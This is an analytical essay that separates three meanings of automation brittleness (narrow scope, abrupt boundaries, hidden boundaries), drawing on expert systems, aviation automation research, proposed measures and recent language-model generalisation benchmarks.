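# Three meanings of automation brittleness: narrow scope, abrupt boundaries and hidden boundaries

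## Automation, expert systems and the origin of the word "brittleness"

Automation is the use of a machine or program to do all or part of a task that a person would otherwise do. Examples include thermostats, autopilots, payroll software and chatbots that draft letters. Engineers call an automated system brittle when it does well on the cases its builders had in mind and badly on others. The word is borrowed from the description of materials such as glass, which bears a load without bending and then snaps. In the early 1980s AI researchers used it for expert systems, programs that held a specialist's knowledge as hand-written rules. Researchers who study pilots and plant operators later used it for the machines those people supervise, and over time it gained more than one meaning.

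Every automated system has a competence envelope, the range of situations in which it performs acceptably. A thermostat works on ordinary cold days but fails if someone stands a hot lamp beside the sensor, because the heating cuts out and the house goes cold. Designers set some of the envelope's limits on purpose. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on process plants and flight decks, describes plants that automate normal running and leave start-up and abnormal conditions to people. Other limits exist because the designers could not work out how to automate a task, so they left it to the operator.

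Designers cannot close the gap by thinking harder. Ten yes-or-no conditions already allow 1,024 combinations, and thirty allow more than a billion. The world also changes after the design is finished. Bainbridge also notes that trainers cannot simulate a fault they do not know about and that written procedures cannot cover every possibility, which is why plants keep an operator to handle the cases that remain. Sussman (2007), in *Building Robust Systems*, calls a system "robust" if it behaves acceptably in more situations than its designers anticipated, and says that such systems are hard to build.

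### How an expert system works, and how one fails

An expert system applies a large stock of knowledge about one specialty to problems in that specialty. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, attribute much of these programs' success to their narrow focus. The builder interviews specialists and writes down what they know as IF–THEN rules. The program compares the IF part of each rule with its stored facts about the current case. When every condition matches, the program carries out the THEN part, which often adds a new fact that may let another rule match.

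Take an invented program that advises gardeners on tomato plants:

1. IF the leaves are yellow AND the soil is dry, THEN the plant lacks water.
2. IF the leaves are yellow AND the soil is moist, THEN the plant lacks nitrogen.
3. IF the plant lacks nitrogen, THEN recommend fertiliser once a week.

A gardener has just painted a fence yellow and splashed paint on the tomato plants. The program asks whether the leaves are yellow and whether the soil is dry or moist, and the gardener answers "yes" and "moist". Rule 2 matches and adds "lacks nitrogen" to the store, rule 3 then matches, and the screen shows a recommendation for weekly fertiliser. Each rule is reasonable, and the program applied each one correctly. But no rule mentions paint, because the people who wrote the rules never thought one would be needed. Even a child who had never grown a tomato would have seen that the leaves were yellow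 because of the paint.

Real systems were much bigger, and their builders could extend them, but only as fast as people could write rules. In 1978 the Digital Equipment Corporation and a group under John McDermott at Carnegie Mellon University began work on R1, a program that checked customers' orders for VAX computers and worked out how the components fitted together. The prototype of early 1980 had about 750 rules. After more than 50 person-years of further effort, the program had about 3,500 and configured over 97% of VAX-11 orders. According to Bobrow and colleagues, roughly half of the 2,500 or so added rules refined the existing knowledge, about 35% let the program handle new types of computer, and about 15% gave it new duties such as laying out cables.

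The best-known medical example is MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. *Some Expert System Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984) reports that MYCIN scored better in this specialty than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and about as well as experts. The paper also describes what happens when a user tells MYCIN that a patient has cholera bacteria in the intestines. MYCIN recommends two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else. This would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die first because cholera's diarrhoea needs urgent treatment. MYCIN's rules covered bacteria, symptoms, tests and antibiotics, but did not include the concept of death.

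MYCIN printed "unrecognized response" when a physician entered a bacterium missing from its list. One example was the bacterium that causes Legionnaires' disease, which doctors came to understand only after the program was finished. That failure wastes a minute of a physician's time. The cholera prescription is more dangerous because it looks like MYCIN's other prescriptions.

McCarthy called expert systems "brittle" because they are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually do not recognise their own limitations. R1 shows that a team with enough money can work on the first problem by adding rules, but this does not specifically address the second.

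### Two proposed cures: more knowledge, or learning

Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, quote McCarthy's definition and add an emphasis on problems that a program's builders did not foresee. They attribute brittleness to expert systems' lack of the general knowledge that people fall back on when their specialist knowledge runs out. *Common Sense Reasoning*, a later paper on the same project, gives examples of this missing knowledge: water makes things wet, and inanimate objects do not get diseases.

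Lenat and colleagues illustrate the problem with a medical rule. If a doctor asks a patient "Do you have x?" and the patient says yes, the program concludes that the patient has x. The rule looks sound to human readers, who already know what doctors, patients and interviews are. The program doesn't have this knowledge, and it would run the same way if the rule's terms were replaced with arbitrary codes. The rule fails when a patient lies about drug use. The builders add an "unless" clause listing the topics people lie about, but they forget some, and the list goes out of date as new topics become embarrassing.

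CYC was to be a vast store of general knowledge that could supply such exceptions itself. In the worked example, the builder tells CYC only that an interview question is a kind of querying. CYC's existing entries class querying as a kind of two-way communication, and the entry for communication lists conditions for success: the listener must understand the message, and the speaker must want to convey it. A further entry, for remembering, requires the memory to be accurate. CYC turns each condition into its negation and so produces a list of ways the medical rule could fail. The patient may have misunderstood the question, misremembered the answer or not wanted to tell the truth. Nobody wrote any of these exceptions for medicine. (CYC would still have to find out which of them applied to the patient in the room, and a list of possible failures does not settle that.)

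Lenat and colleagues planned to encode by hand about 400 articles from a one-volume desk encyclopedia, together with the common sense that the articles' writers took for granted. They would then hire 10 to 50 people to enter the remaining 30,000 or so articles, which they estimated would take about 150 person-years. They saw no way to automate the work, because AI at the time could extract practically nothing from raw text.

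Lenat (1995) recalled starting with "little chance of success" and described the hand-entered knowledge as a critical mass from which machine learning could take over in the mid-1990s. The hand work went on much longer. Cycorp's *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021) reports 35 years of effort and tens of millions of rules. These figures measure labour and give little indication of how often a system built on Cyc still meets a case outside its rules. *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* rejects the whole approach, arguing that the everyday understanding people use to cope with the world has turned out not to fit into rules and features, however many are written.

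In a 1986 chapter called "Escaping Brittleness", John Holland, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, kept the IF–THEN rules but wanted the system to write and revise them itself. In a book published the same year, Holland and his co-authors promised learning without the brittleness "characteristic of most expert systems", a passage Bull and Kovacs quote at the start of their introduction to *Foundations of Learning Classifier Systems*. Holland attributed brittleness to fixed rules in a world of what he called "perpetual novelty", rather than to missing knowledge, as Lenat did.

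In the mechanism Forrest and Mitchell (2016) describe, each rule has a strength, and the rules that match a situation compete to act. When an action earns a reward, its rule gains strength and passes some of the gain back to the earlier rules that led to it. A genetic algorithm, a search method that Holland modelled on evolution, recombines parts of successful rules into new ones. The new rules start out weak, so they do not disrupt how the system handles familiar situations, but they can act when no strong rule matches.

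In the tomato example, such a system might eventually evolve an exception: if the leaves are yellow, the soil is moist and the colour rubs off, do nothing. It could do so only if it could detect that the colour rubs off, and only after giving enough bad advice to learn from. It would still recommend fertiliser to the first gardener who painted the leaves. Holland's approach is meant to help a system recover after a surprise, whereas Lenat's is meant to supply the necessary knowledge beforehand. Researchers later applied Holland's systems to poker and to the control of gas pipelines, though Forrest and Mitchell report that other ways of learning from reward are now more popular.

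### From the program to the person using it

McCarthy thought a physician would recognise that the cholera prescription was incomplete and look elsewhere for the rest of the treatment. Some of the medical experts he consulted were less sure, and called MYCIN unusable outside experiments because it did not recognise its own limits. McCarthy suspected that programmers like to think their users are idiots. The disagreement is about how physicians would use MYCIN, so studying its rules alone could not settle it.

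Human factors researchers, who study how people use equipment, had already started work on that problem in industrial plants. Bainbridge points out that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure. Suppose a tank springs a leak. The controller opens the inlet wider to hold the level steady, so the gauge looks normal until the inlet can open no further. The operator then has to take over a plant in serious trouble, with skills that have faded through lack of use. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, and warned against copying the gradual decline that people show under strain. Gradual decline can make a failure harder to notice, even though it seems like the opposite of brittleness.

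The field's largest body of cases comes from airliners. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, draw on flight simulations, surveys and incident reports. Pilots typically asked questions about their autoflight systems such as "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?" Crews mostly discovered a misunderstanding from the aircraft's movement, for instance when it flew through the altitude at which they expected it to level off, and the displays seldom alerted them earlier. Woods and Sarter found that the risk of such surprises was greatest when the automation acts without an immediate instruction, pilots have gaps in their understanding of how it works, and feedback is weak. Manufacturers sometimes replied that the system had performed as designed, but a system could do so and still surprise its crew.

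Researchers in this field adopted the word "brittle" for decision aids as well as cockpits. Some gave pilots flight-planning software that offered poor advice in certain cases and studied what the pilots then chose. David Woods came to define brittleness by how suddenly performance collapses when events push a system past its boundary. Research now covered how a program's errors affected the person relying on it, as well as the errors themselves.

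### Pretraining and the return of the question

Developers of today's AI models start from raw text, an approach that Lenat and colleagues had ruled out for their own time. A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, developers run an enormous and varied collection of text, images and computer code through it. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, and the training procedure adjusts the numbers to make the piece that actually came next more probable. (Formally, training lowers the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct piece.) A model will be better at predicting the last word of "She wiped the yellow paint off the leaf, and underneath it was green" if its numbers encode something about paint and leaves. Over trillions of such predictions,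 it absorbs a great deal of what CYC's staff were typing in by hand, without anyone writing rules.

A pretrained model continues text, which is not the same as being useful. In post-training, developers train it further on examples of good answers, on people's choices between rival answers, and on tasks that can be graded, such as writing a program that runs. As in Holland's method, the model changes according to what earns reward, and Forrest and Mitchell count his method among the forerunners of modern reinforcement learning. One difference that matters for brittleness is that Holland wanted a system that keeps adapting while in use, whereas developers normally fix a model's numbers before they release it.

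The result is a general-purpose model, which a company offers for many kinds of task, such as legal drafting, programming, planning travel and growing tomatoes. A gardener can mention the freshly painted fence in passing and get a sensible reply, even though no developer planned for fences to come up. This is an enormous change from the systems in McCarthy's first complaint, which were difficult to extend beyond their designers' original scope.

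R1's builders could open the rule base and list the computers it covered. The makers and users of a general-purpose model have no such list. Such a model could handle a thousand times as many situations as R1 and still have an abrupt boundary, where its performance suddenly collapses. It could also have a hidden boundary, beyond which it gives wrong answers that look as good as all its others, as MYCIN did over cholera.

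## Three meanings of brittleness and how to tell them apart

Published definitions of brittleness describe different properties. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report for the Air Force on how people and AI systems work together, lists brittleness first among AI's limits. It defines a brittle system as one that performs well only in situations covered by its programming or training data. In a new class of situation, the system may over-generalise from what it has learned. Even a system that learns on the job needs time, repeated experience and feedback, and may perform badly in the meantime. This definition concerns the range of situations a system can handle. The report does not address how suddenly performance drops at the edge of that range, and it discusses operators' poor understanding of their machines separately, as "automation confusion".

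The National Academies report cites "Woods, 2016" for this definition, which its reference list identifies as David Woods's three-page essay "The Risks of Autonomy: Doyle's Catch". The catch, named after the control engineer John Doyle, is that modern simulation tools make it fairly easy to demonstrate almost anything under idealised conditions, while the real world is seldom ideal. This fits a definition by coverage reasonably well, so the citation is sound. However, Woods published another relevant paper that year. *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* defines brittleness as a "rapid fall off or collapse of performance" when events push a system past its boundaries, which is a different property from coverage. A reader who searches for Woods's 2016 definition of brittleness can easily find this paper instead and take the other meaning from it.

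In the paper on graceful extensibility, Woods also writes that a boundary can be "crisp or blurred, static or dynamic, well-modeled or misunderstood". The last pair describes people's knowledge of the boundary, which Woods distinguishes from the collapse itself. Woods adds that stakeholders easily misjudge where the boundary lies and become overconfident in their estimates.

The same paper also defines a brittle system as one with too little capacity to stretch when demands threaten to exhaust its resources, a definition Woods considers easier to act on. Suppose two emergency departments treat tonight's patients equally well, but one has two free beds and the other has twenty. A coach crash would overwhelm only the department with two. Counting free beds can warn managers that a collapse is near (Woods calls one form of collapse decompensation), but it measures a cause of abrupt failure,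 not how abrupt the failure would be.

Two other papers describe brittleness in ways close to McCarthy's complaint that expert systems were hard to extend. *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* (Smith, McCoy and Layton, 1997) traces the problem to designers' inability to anticipate every scenario. *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (Cummings, 2021) uses the word for a failure to generalise outside a narrow set of assumptions, with regional accents as an example.

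Bush, Hershey and Vosburgh (1999), in *Brittle System Analysis*, define brittleness as a sudden, steep decline in performance. They also borrow "hardness" from materials science for how well a system performs within its tolerance, and "ductility" for how well it performs outside it. They compare a high-performing system that declines steeply with a lower-performing one that declines more gently. A buyer who tested both only under normal conditions would choose the first.

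*A resilience glossary shaped by context* (2023), a review of terms that researchers use for critical infrastructure, also defines brittleness as sudden collapse past a threshold. It credits Woods with coining the term, although McCarthy had applied it to expert systems by 1984. The glossary's literature search found 64 papers on resilience that used the word "brittle". Two discussed brittleness in energy or transport systems, and neither defined it clearly.

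Charles Billings, who studied aircraft automation at NASA, gave a definition that is harder to classify. The abstract of Billings (1996), *Human-Centered Aviation Automation*, relates incidents and accidents to the automation's complexity, autonomy, coupling and opacity. *Pitfalls of Automation* summarises a talk from the following year in which Billings listed brittleness as a separate item, meaning that the system performs well within the envelope of its design "but behaves unpredictably otherwise". "Unpredictably" could mean that results vary wildly outside the envelope or that operators cannot foresee them. A machine that always stopped at its limit would be brittle by Woods's definition, but arguably not by Billings's.

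Writers have since used "brittleness" to describe the people who run machines as well as the machines themselves. In *Solving the brittleness problem*, Mohrmann (2026) applies the word to how airline crews respond to opaque and ambiguous situations.

### Measuring scope, abruptness and hiddenness

Each meaning can have its own measure, and all the measures start from the tasks that people bring to a system. For any task *x*, let *p(x)* be the chance that the system's result is good enough for whoever needs it. For a postal machine that reads handwritten addresses, *x* is an envelope and *p(x)* is the chance that the machine sends it to the right town.

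Scope is the share of demand that the system handles acceptably. Let *w(x)* be the fraction of all requests that are for task *x*, so that the fractions add up to 1, and let *t* be the lowest success rate that users will accept. Then:

scope = the sum of *w(x)* over every task for which *p(x)* is at least *t*

Suppose 70% of envelopes are written in neat capitals, which the machine reads correctly 99% of the time. Another 25% are in joined-up handwriting, which it reads correctly 85% of the time, and the remaining 5% are smudged, which it reads correctly 20% of the time. If the post office requires 95% accuracy on each type, the machine's scope is 70%, because only the neat capitals meet that standard. Counting styles instead of envelopes can mislead, since a machine that could read nine styles of handwriting out of ten would still have a narrow scope if most people wrote in the tenth.

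Measuring abruptness requires a scale along which tasks get harder, which for the postal machine could be the percentage of the ink that is smudged. The width of the boundary is the distance on this scale between the point where the success rate has fallen to 90% and the point where it has fallen to 10%. A smaller width means a more abrupt boundary. If the machine reads 90% of envelopes correctly when 30% of the ink is smudged, and 10% of them when 35% is smudged, the width is 5 percentage points of smudging. The width would be the same if the fall happened between 60% and 65%, although the machine could then read many more envelopes.

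Hiddenness is the gap between the system's actual chance of success on a task, *p(x)*, and the user's estimate of that chance, *q(x)*. We take the estimate at the last moment when the user can still decide whether to rely on the result, and measure the gap as |*p(x)* − *q(x)*|. If the postal machine drops unreadable envelopes into a tray, the clerk's estimate for those envelopes falls to zero in time for the clerk to sort them by hand. If the machine guesses the wrong town instead, the clerk's estimate stays high and the envelope goes to the wrong place.

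To get a single figure, take the average gap for tasks inside the competence envelope and the average gap for tasks outside it, then average the two. Suppose a system always succeeds inside its envelope and always fails outside. A user who cannot tell the tasks apart, and expects 95% success on every one, has a gap of 5 points inside and 95 points outside, which gives a score of 50. A more pessimistic user who expects 60% on every task has gaps of 40 and 60 and also scores 50. Someone who knows exactly where the envelope ends scores zero. (A plain average over all tasks would work badly here. When failures are rare, a user could get a good score by trusting everything and never thinking about them.)

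### All eight combinations

If the three properties are separate, every combination should be possible. One combination has figured in an aircraft accident. *Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019) describes the DC-9 airliner's warning system for wind shear, a sharp change of wind over a short distance. Its designers had the system suppress the warning for seven seconds while the flaps deploy. On 2 July 1994 an aircraft crashed at Charlotte after meeting severe wind shear at 275 feet with its flaps in motion. The gap in coverage was brief but complete, and pilots hear nothing both when the warning is suppressed and when the air is calm.

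The other seven examples in this table are invented.

| Scope | Boundary | To the user | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Abrupt | Hidden | A plant-identification app covers one island's flora, but most of its users live on the mainland. Its success rate collapses over a few kilometres of sea, and it still displays a definite name for every photograph. |
| Narrow | Abrupt | Visible | An automatic car wash at a lorry stop takes vehicles up to 2 metres high. A bar hanging at the entrance stops anything taller, which is most of the traffic. |
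| Narrow | Gradual | Hidden | A wristband measures the pulse well at rest and less well the harder its wearer exercises. The owner wears it only for hard sessions at the gym, where it always displays a clear number. |
| Narrow | Gradual | Visible | A robot mower works in a village where most gardens are steep. The steeper the lawn, the more tufts it leaves, and the owners can see them. |
| Broad | Abrupt | Hidden | The DC-9's wind-shear warning works for nearly all of an approach and cuts out while the flaps deploy. |
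| Broad | Abrupt | Visible | A lift carries almost every load that people bring to it. Above its rated weight it stays where it is and a buzzer sounds. |
| Broad | Gradual | Hidden | A carbon monoxide alarm detects almost every leak in its first years. Its sensor then slowly loses sensitivity while the power light stays green. |
| Broad | Gradual | Visible | A dishwasher cleans most loads. The longer food has dried on, the more of it remains, and anyone unloading the machine can see it. |

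Knowing two of the properties is therefore not enough to infer the third. The table also shows how much scope depends on demand. The car wash has a narrow scope only because it stands at a lorry stop, and at a supermarket the same machine could wash nearly every vehicle that arrived. The table doesn't show how common each combination is, and some may be much rarer than others.

### Twenty task types against ninety-five

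Suppose an office has 1,000 tasks a month, spread evenly over 100 types, and each task takes a clerk one hour. The office could use either of two programs, Twenty or Ninety-five. Twenty always succeeds on 20 of the types and returns the rest untouched. Ninety-five always succeeds on 95 types and always fails on the other 5, producing wrong results that look like its correct ones.

Twenty has a scope of 20% and Ninety-five has a scope of 95%. Twenty's hiddenness is zero, because by the time a clerk has to rely on a result, the program has either done the task or handed it back. Ninety-five's hiddenness is 50 when the clerk cannot tell its good types from its bad ones. Neither program's abruptness can be measured, because the 100 types have no order along which to measure a fall.

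Which program serves the office better depends on how long a silent failure takes to correct. With Twenty, clerks spend 800 hours a month doing 800 tasks by hand. With Ninety-five, they do none by hand, but 50 wrong results go out every month. If each takes 16 hours to correct, the two programs require the same amount of staff time. At 20 hours each, Ninety-five saves no time compared with having no program.

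Now suppose that a silent failure creates 40 hours of work, perhaps because it leads to a dispute with a customer, and that a clerk can check a result in half an hour.

| Way of working | Clerks' hours per month |
|---|---|
| No program | 1,000 |
| Twenty | 800 |
| Ninety-five, with no checks | 2,000 |
| Ninety-five, with a check on every result | 550 |
| Ninety-five, when clerks know the 5 bad types | 50 |

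Of the 550 hours, 500 go to checking and 50 to redoing the failed tasks. Clerks who knew the five bad types would do those 50 tasks themselves and skip the checks. The hidden boundary therefore adds 500 hours of work a month, even though no wrong result reaches a customer. These figures assume that checks catch every failure. If clerks miss one failure in ten, five wrong results go out and take up 200 hours, and the total rises to 745, not far below Twenty's 800.

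An engineer could fairly call either program brittle, but the office could not tell from that word what to buy. Twenty needs to cover more types. Ninety-five would be much more useful if the clerks had a list of five names, even with no change to the program.

### What the measures depend on

Scope depends on the threshold, and changing the threshold can reverse which of two systems has the wider scope. Suppose one translation program gets 90% of every kind of document right. A rival gets 99.9% right for half of all documents and none right for the other half. With a threshold of 80%, the first has a scope of 100% and the rival 50%. With a threshold of 95%, the first drops to zero and the rival stays at 50%. A restaurant translating menus and a hospital translating drug labels would therefore each be right to call a different program narrow. *Quantifying "Cliffs" in Design Space* (2014),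 a paper on physical systems whose performance drops steeply, notes that even the reduced performance may meet the designer's needs. In that case the drop lies inside the competence envelope and is not a boundary for that user.

A scope figure should therefore be given with its threshold. It also needs a date, because demand changes. Users who are pleased with a program may start bringing it harder work, and its scope then shrinks even though nobody has altered it.

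Abruptness also depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose one program's success rate falls from 90% on one-minute tasks to 10% on 16-minute tasks, and another's falls from 90% on one-hour tasks to 10% on 16-hour tasks. The widths are 15 minutes and 900 minutes, so the first boundary looks sixty times as abrupt. But in doublings of task length, both widths are four. Both scales are valid, and which is more useful depends on the decision. Minutes suit someone who adds a few minutes' work at a time, while doublings suit someone deciding whether to hand over a job twice as long as the last one.

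Averages can also make an abrupt boundary look gradual. Suppose a program summarises ten kinds of document, each equally common. It handles the first kind perfectly up to one page, the second up to two pages and so on up to ten, and it fails completely on anything longer. Each kind has an abrupt boundary, but the success rate over all kinds falls steadily, from 90% at two pages to 10% at ten. A manager who saw only the combined rate would expect a gradual decline, even though a clerk who handled only the third kind would get perfect summaries at three pages and useless ones at four. Anyone who reports a boundary's width should therefore state which tasks were averaged.

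Hiddenness depends on the user. A physician might see that MYCIN's cholera prescription was incomplete when a patient at home would not, so any reported figure should specify the users it describes. Hiddenness is still a real property, like the legibility of print, which varies between readers and which opticians measure without difficulty. Measuring hiddenness takes more work than measuring scope because researchers have to collect people's estimates before those people learn the results, and estimates change as users gain experience.

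The definition counts both overestimates and underestimates of what a system can do. Woods holds that systems are in general more brittle than stakeholders realise, which would mean that people tend to overestimate them. But Woods is generalising from case studies of organisations, and some users will underestimate some systems. A bookkeeper who wrongly believes that a program cannot add will go on adding by hand. This wastes time but is much less likely to cause an accident than overestimating the program would be, so a report on hiddenness should give overestimates and underestimates separately.

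### Abrupt boundaries are often hidden too

The most serious objection to the scheme is that abrupt and hidden boundaries may be the same problem in practice. When a system fails all at once, its users have no earlier, smaller failures to learn from, so they find out where the boundary is only after the system has failed.

Two hypothetical delivery drones each complete half their flights in a wind of 30 km/h. One drone's success rate falls from 90% to 10% between 29 and 31 km/h, while the other's falls linearly by the same amount between 20 and 40 km/h. If a gauge accurate to within 1 km/h reads 30, the chance of success is between 46% and 54% for the drone with the wide boundary, but between 10% and 90% for the drone with the narrow one. Even an operator who knows both curves perfectly therefore has a far worse estimate for the drone with the abrupt boundary. *Quantifying "Cliffs" in Design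 Space* reaches a similar conclusion about physical systems and describes cliffs as regions of uncertain performance.

Experience makes the difference larger. An operator who has never seen either curve will lose three flights in ten with the gradual drone at 25 km/h, and can work out that wind is a problem. The abrupt drone will show little sign of trouble at that speed. *Big is Fragile* (2016), an essay on scale, cites research on highly interconnected networks that typically break abruptly and take people by surprise, but it treats hidden fragility as a separate property. It predicts that hidden fragility will be the norm in systems that experts design, based on psychological theory rather than a count of such systems.

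The link is real, but it has exceptions. Some abrupt collapses give advance signs to people who know where to look. *Resilience* (2026), which discusses open-source software projects with detailed records of their history, reports "critical slowing down" before a breakdown, a pattern known from ecology in which a system takes longer and longer to recover from small disturbances. Tracking recovery times might reveal this pattern, which someone who tracked only the project's output could miss. An abrupt boundary can also be easier to mark than a gradual one. A lift's maker can put its limit on a metal plate as a single number, but no single number would describe the dishwasher's limit.

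Gradual decline can go unnoticed for a long time, as with Bainbridge's camouflaged failures and the carbon monoxide alarm in the table. An engineer who made a system's boundary more gradual in the hope of making it visible might therefore make it harder to notice. It is safer to measure abruptness and visibility separately and expect them to be correlated.

### Unreliability and opacity

Brittleness is easy to confuse with random unreliability, because both can produce the same overall success rate. Suppose two transcription services each get 90% of recordings right. One has a 90% chance of success each time a user submits a recording, even one that failed before. The other receives recordings in ten equally common regional accents, and always succeeds on nine of them and always fails on the tenth.

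If a user submits each recording three times and accepts any transcript that appears at least twice, the random service gets 97.2% of recordings right, because two or more failures in three attempts are uncommon. The other service stays at 90%. On the tenth accent it may return the same wrong transcript three times, and the user could easily mistake the agreement for confirmation. The failures also affect different people. Everyone who uses the random service gets an occasional error, while speakers with the tenth accent never get anything useful from the other service. The random service may be too unreliable for a court, but it has no boundary between good recordings and bad ones, so none of the three meanings of brittleness describes its fault.

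Opacity is a separate property. People call a system opaque when they cannot inspect or understand how it works inside. Few passengers could explain a lift's control circuits, but the plate and the buzzer show them its limit. By contrast, anyone can follow the three rules of the invented tomato program, but a gardener could read them all without thinking of yellow paint. Users need to know which tasks will succeed, and they may not learn this even from a full view of the mechanism.

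Opacity can still help hide a boundary. The National Academies report points out that people cannot easily inspect the features and logic that many machine-learning systems use, so biases from limited training data may go undetected. An inspector can start looking for a boundary in a readable set of rules, but can find an opaque system's boundary only by testing it on tasks that someone thinks to try.

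Billings used "opacity" more narrowly, for a machine that gives poor feedback about what it is doing and why. An accident near Strasbourg on 20 January 1992, which Gawron describes, shows how that differs from a hidden boundary. The crew of an Airbus A320 had set the autopilot to descend at 3,300 feet per minute instead of at an angle of 3.3 degrees. The two displays looked very similar, and the pilots did not notice the mistake in time. Descending at a set rate was well within the autopilot's competence, so knowing the exact limits of that competence would not have helped them. They were wrong about which task they had given the autopilot, and a clearer display might have saved them.

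## Narrow scope, and how far broad pretraining removes it

R1's builders widened its scope one rule at a time, whereas a general-purpose model can discuss VAX computers, tomato plants and cholera in a single conversation. The contrast suggests an argument that broad pretraining does away with narrow scope:

1. An automated system has a narrow scope because its builders covered only a few of the situations it would meet.
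2. Broad pretraining covers vastly more situations than any team of builders could write down.
3. A pretrained model can also recombine what it has learned, so it can handle situations that its training data never contained.
4. Therefore a broadly pretrained model does not have a narrow scope.

The argument fits the older systems well. MYCIN had no concept of death because nobody gave it one, whereas a model trained on medical textbooks has thousands of examples of the concept in its training data. But scope is the share of demand that a system handles to a given standard, and the argument's premises are about neither demand nor standards. Training data could cover a billion situations and still omit most of what one customer needs. A model could also attempt every task people bring to it and do few of them well enough.

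### How pretraining widens scope

Broad pretraining widens a model's scope largely because the training text is varied. People write about splashed paint, lying patients and faulty gauges for their own reasons, and a model trained on their writing learns many cases that a designer would never think to list. No collection of text contains every situation, though, so the argument depends heavily on the model's ability to combine what it has learned to handle new ones.

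Recombination is possible because training adjusts a single set of numbers on all the text, so what a model learns from one kind of text can improve its work on another. AI researchers call this transfer. Suppose a model was trained on a lot of English text about leases and a lot of Welsh text, but almost no Welsh text about leases. If it represents "tenant" in roughly the same way in both languages, it can answer a question in Welsh about a tenant's deposit.

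Someone who wrote separate instructions for every combination of 1,000 subjects, 50 languages and 40 kinds of document would need 2,000,000 sets, but a model that learned subjects, languages and kinds of document separately would have only 1,090 things to learn. In practice, subjects are not fully independent of language. Housing law in Wales differs from housing law in England, so a model that combined fluent Welsh with the law of England would give some Welsh tenants bad advice.

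A model can also pick up a new task from examples in its prompt, the text a user gives it. This is called in-context learning. Suppose a housing association files repair requests under its own codes. A clerk pastes in three old requests with their codes: "tap drips" is W1, "water pouring through ceiling" is W3, and "no heating, baby in the house" is H3. The clerk then asks for the code for a lukewarm radiator. A capable model answers H1, because the letter seems to stand for water or heating and the digit for urgency.

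The association's code appears nowhere in the training data. But that data is full of tables, price lists and exercises in which the earlier lines determine the later ones, and a model predicts the later lines better if it can find the pattern in the earlier ones. Finding the pattern in a conversation does not change the model's weights, so someone has to supply the examples again in each new conversation.

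Pretraining accounts for only part of the breadth of today's models. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find in the *International AI Safety Report* that improvements increasingly come from post-training and from letting models use more computing power when they answer. Since post-training starts from a pretrained model, it is hard to say which stage produced a given ability.

### Coverage or generalisation

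A model may succeed at a task because it met something almost identical in training (coverage) or because it worked out the answer from only distantly related material (generalisation). A system that depended entirely on coverage would be like an expert system with an extremely long list of rules, and would fail on any task those rules didn't cover.

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, checked this for arithmetic. Their model, GPT-3, got about 80% of three-digit additions right after seeing some examples in its prompt. They searched its training data for 2,000 such sums and found 17. The search covered only two written forms of each sum, but GPT-3 was clearly not looking up most of its answers. It got fewer than one in ten five-digit additions right, so it had not learned the method taught in schools either.

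In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) kept the procedure for a task the same and varied how common the material was. One task was to decode a cipher that shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so the method is the same whatever the message says. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely string of words, and 13% when it was an unlikely one.

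In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu and colleagues (2023) instead changed the rules of familiar tasks. For example, they asked models to add in base 9, which uses only the digits 0 to 8, so 15 + 17 makes 33 instead of 32. The models did much better than guessing on such variants, but consistently worse than on the usual versions.

These results fall between what coverage alone would produce and what a fully general method would produce. A model that only recited would score close to zero on the rare versions, and one with a general method would do about as well on them as on the common versions. People are also slower and less accurate in base 9, so a gap like this does not by itself show that a system cannot generalise. But tests on common material overstate how well the system will do on rare material, which is where narrow systems usually fail.

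Developers have since trained "reasoning" models to write out intermediate steps before they answer. In 2024, McCoy and colleagues tested one of the first, OpenAI's o1, on their earlier tasks. It improved most on rare versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. On the cipher, it got 92% of the most likely messages right and 47% of the least likely.

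In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) altered difficult mathematics problems so that the usual method no longer worked. Two early reasoning models scored about 16 and 13 percentage points lower than on the original problems. Some of their errors came from applying the usual method anyway. The National Academies included this kind of over-generalising in their definition of brittleness.

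Those models are about two years old, and current ones are far more capable but still somewhat sensitive to wording and detail. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly and colleagues found that the five best models averaged 86% on easy questions when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants.

Solving open problems in mathematics is better evidence of generalisation than solving altered textbook exercises, because no training text can contain a solution that nobody has found. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name had helped to solve long-open problems. The training data surely contained many of the techniques, but combining them in a way that no mathematician had managed is the kind of recombination that the argument for broad scope requires.

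### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, measures how well a system copes with tasks it has not seen before. It consists of small video games without instructions. A player presses buttons, watches what happens, and has to work out both the rules and the goal. People could solve every game at launch, but the foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the most capable models of the time scored under 1%.

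GPT-6 Astra later scored 99.9%. In OpenAI's announcement, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation says that the model used actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100%. The foundation verified the result, which Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

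Both scores come from a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models. MindStudio, a software company, explains that the adaptation matters because it preserves a model's reasoning from one step to the next, as products such as ChatGPT may do in normal use. On the standard setup, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a higher score of 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on that setup.

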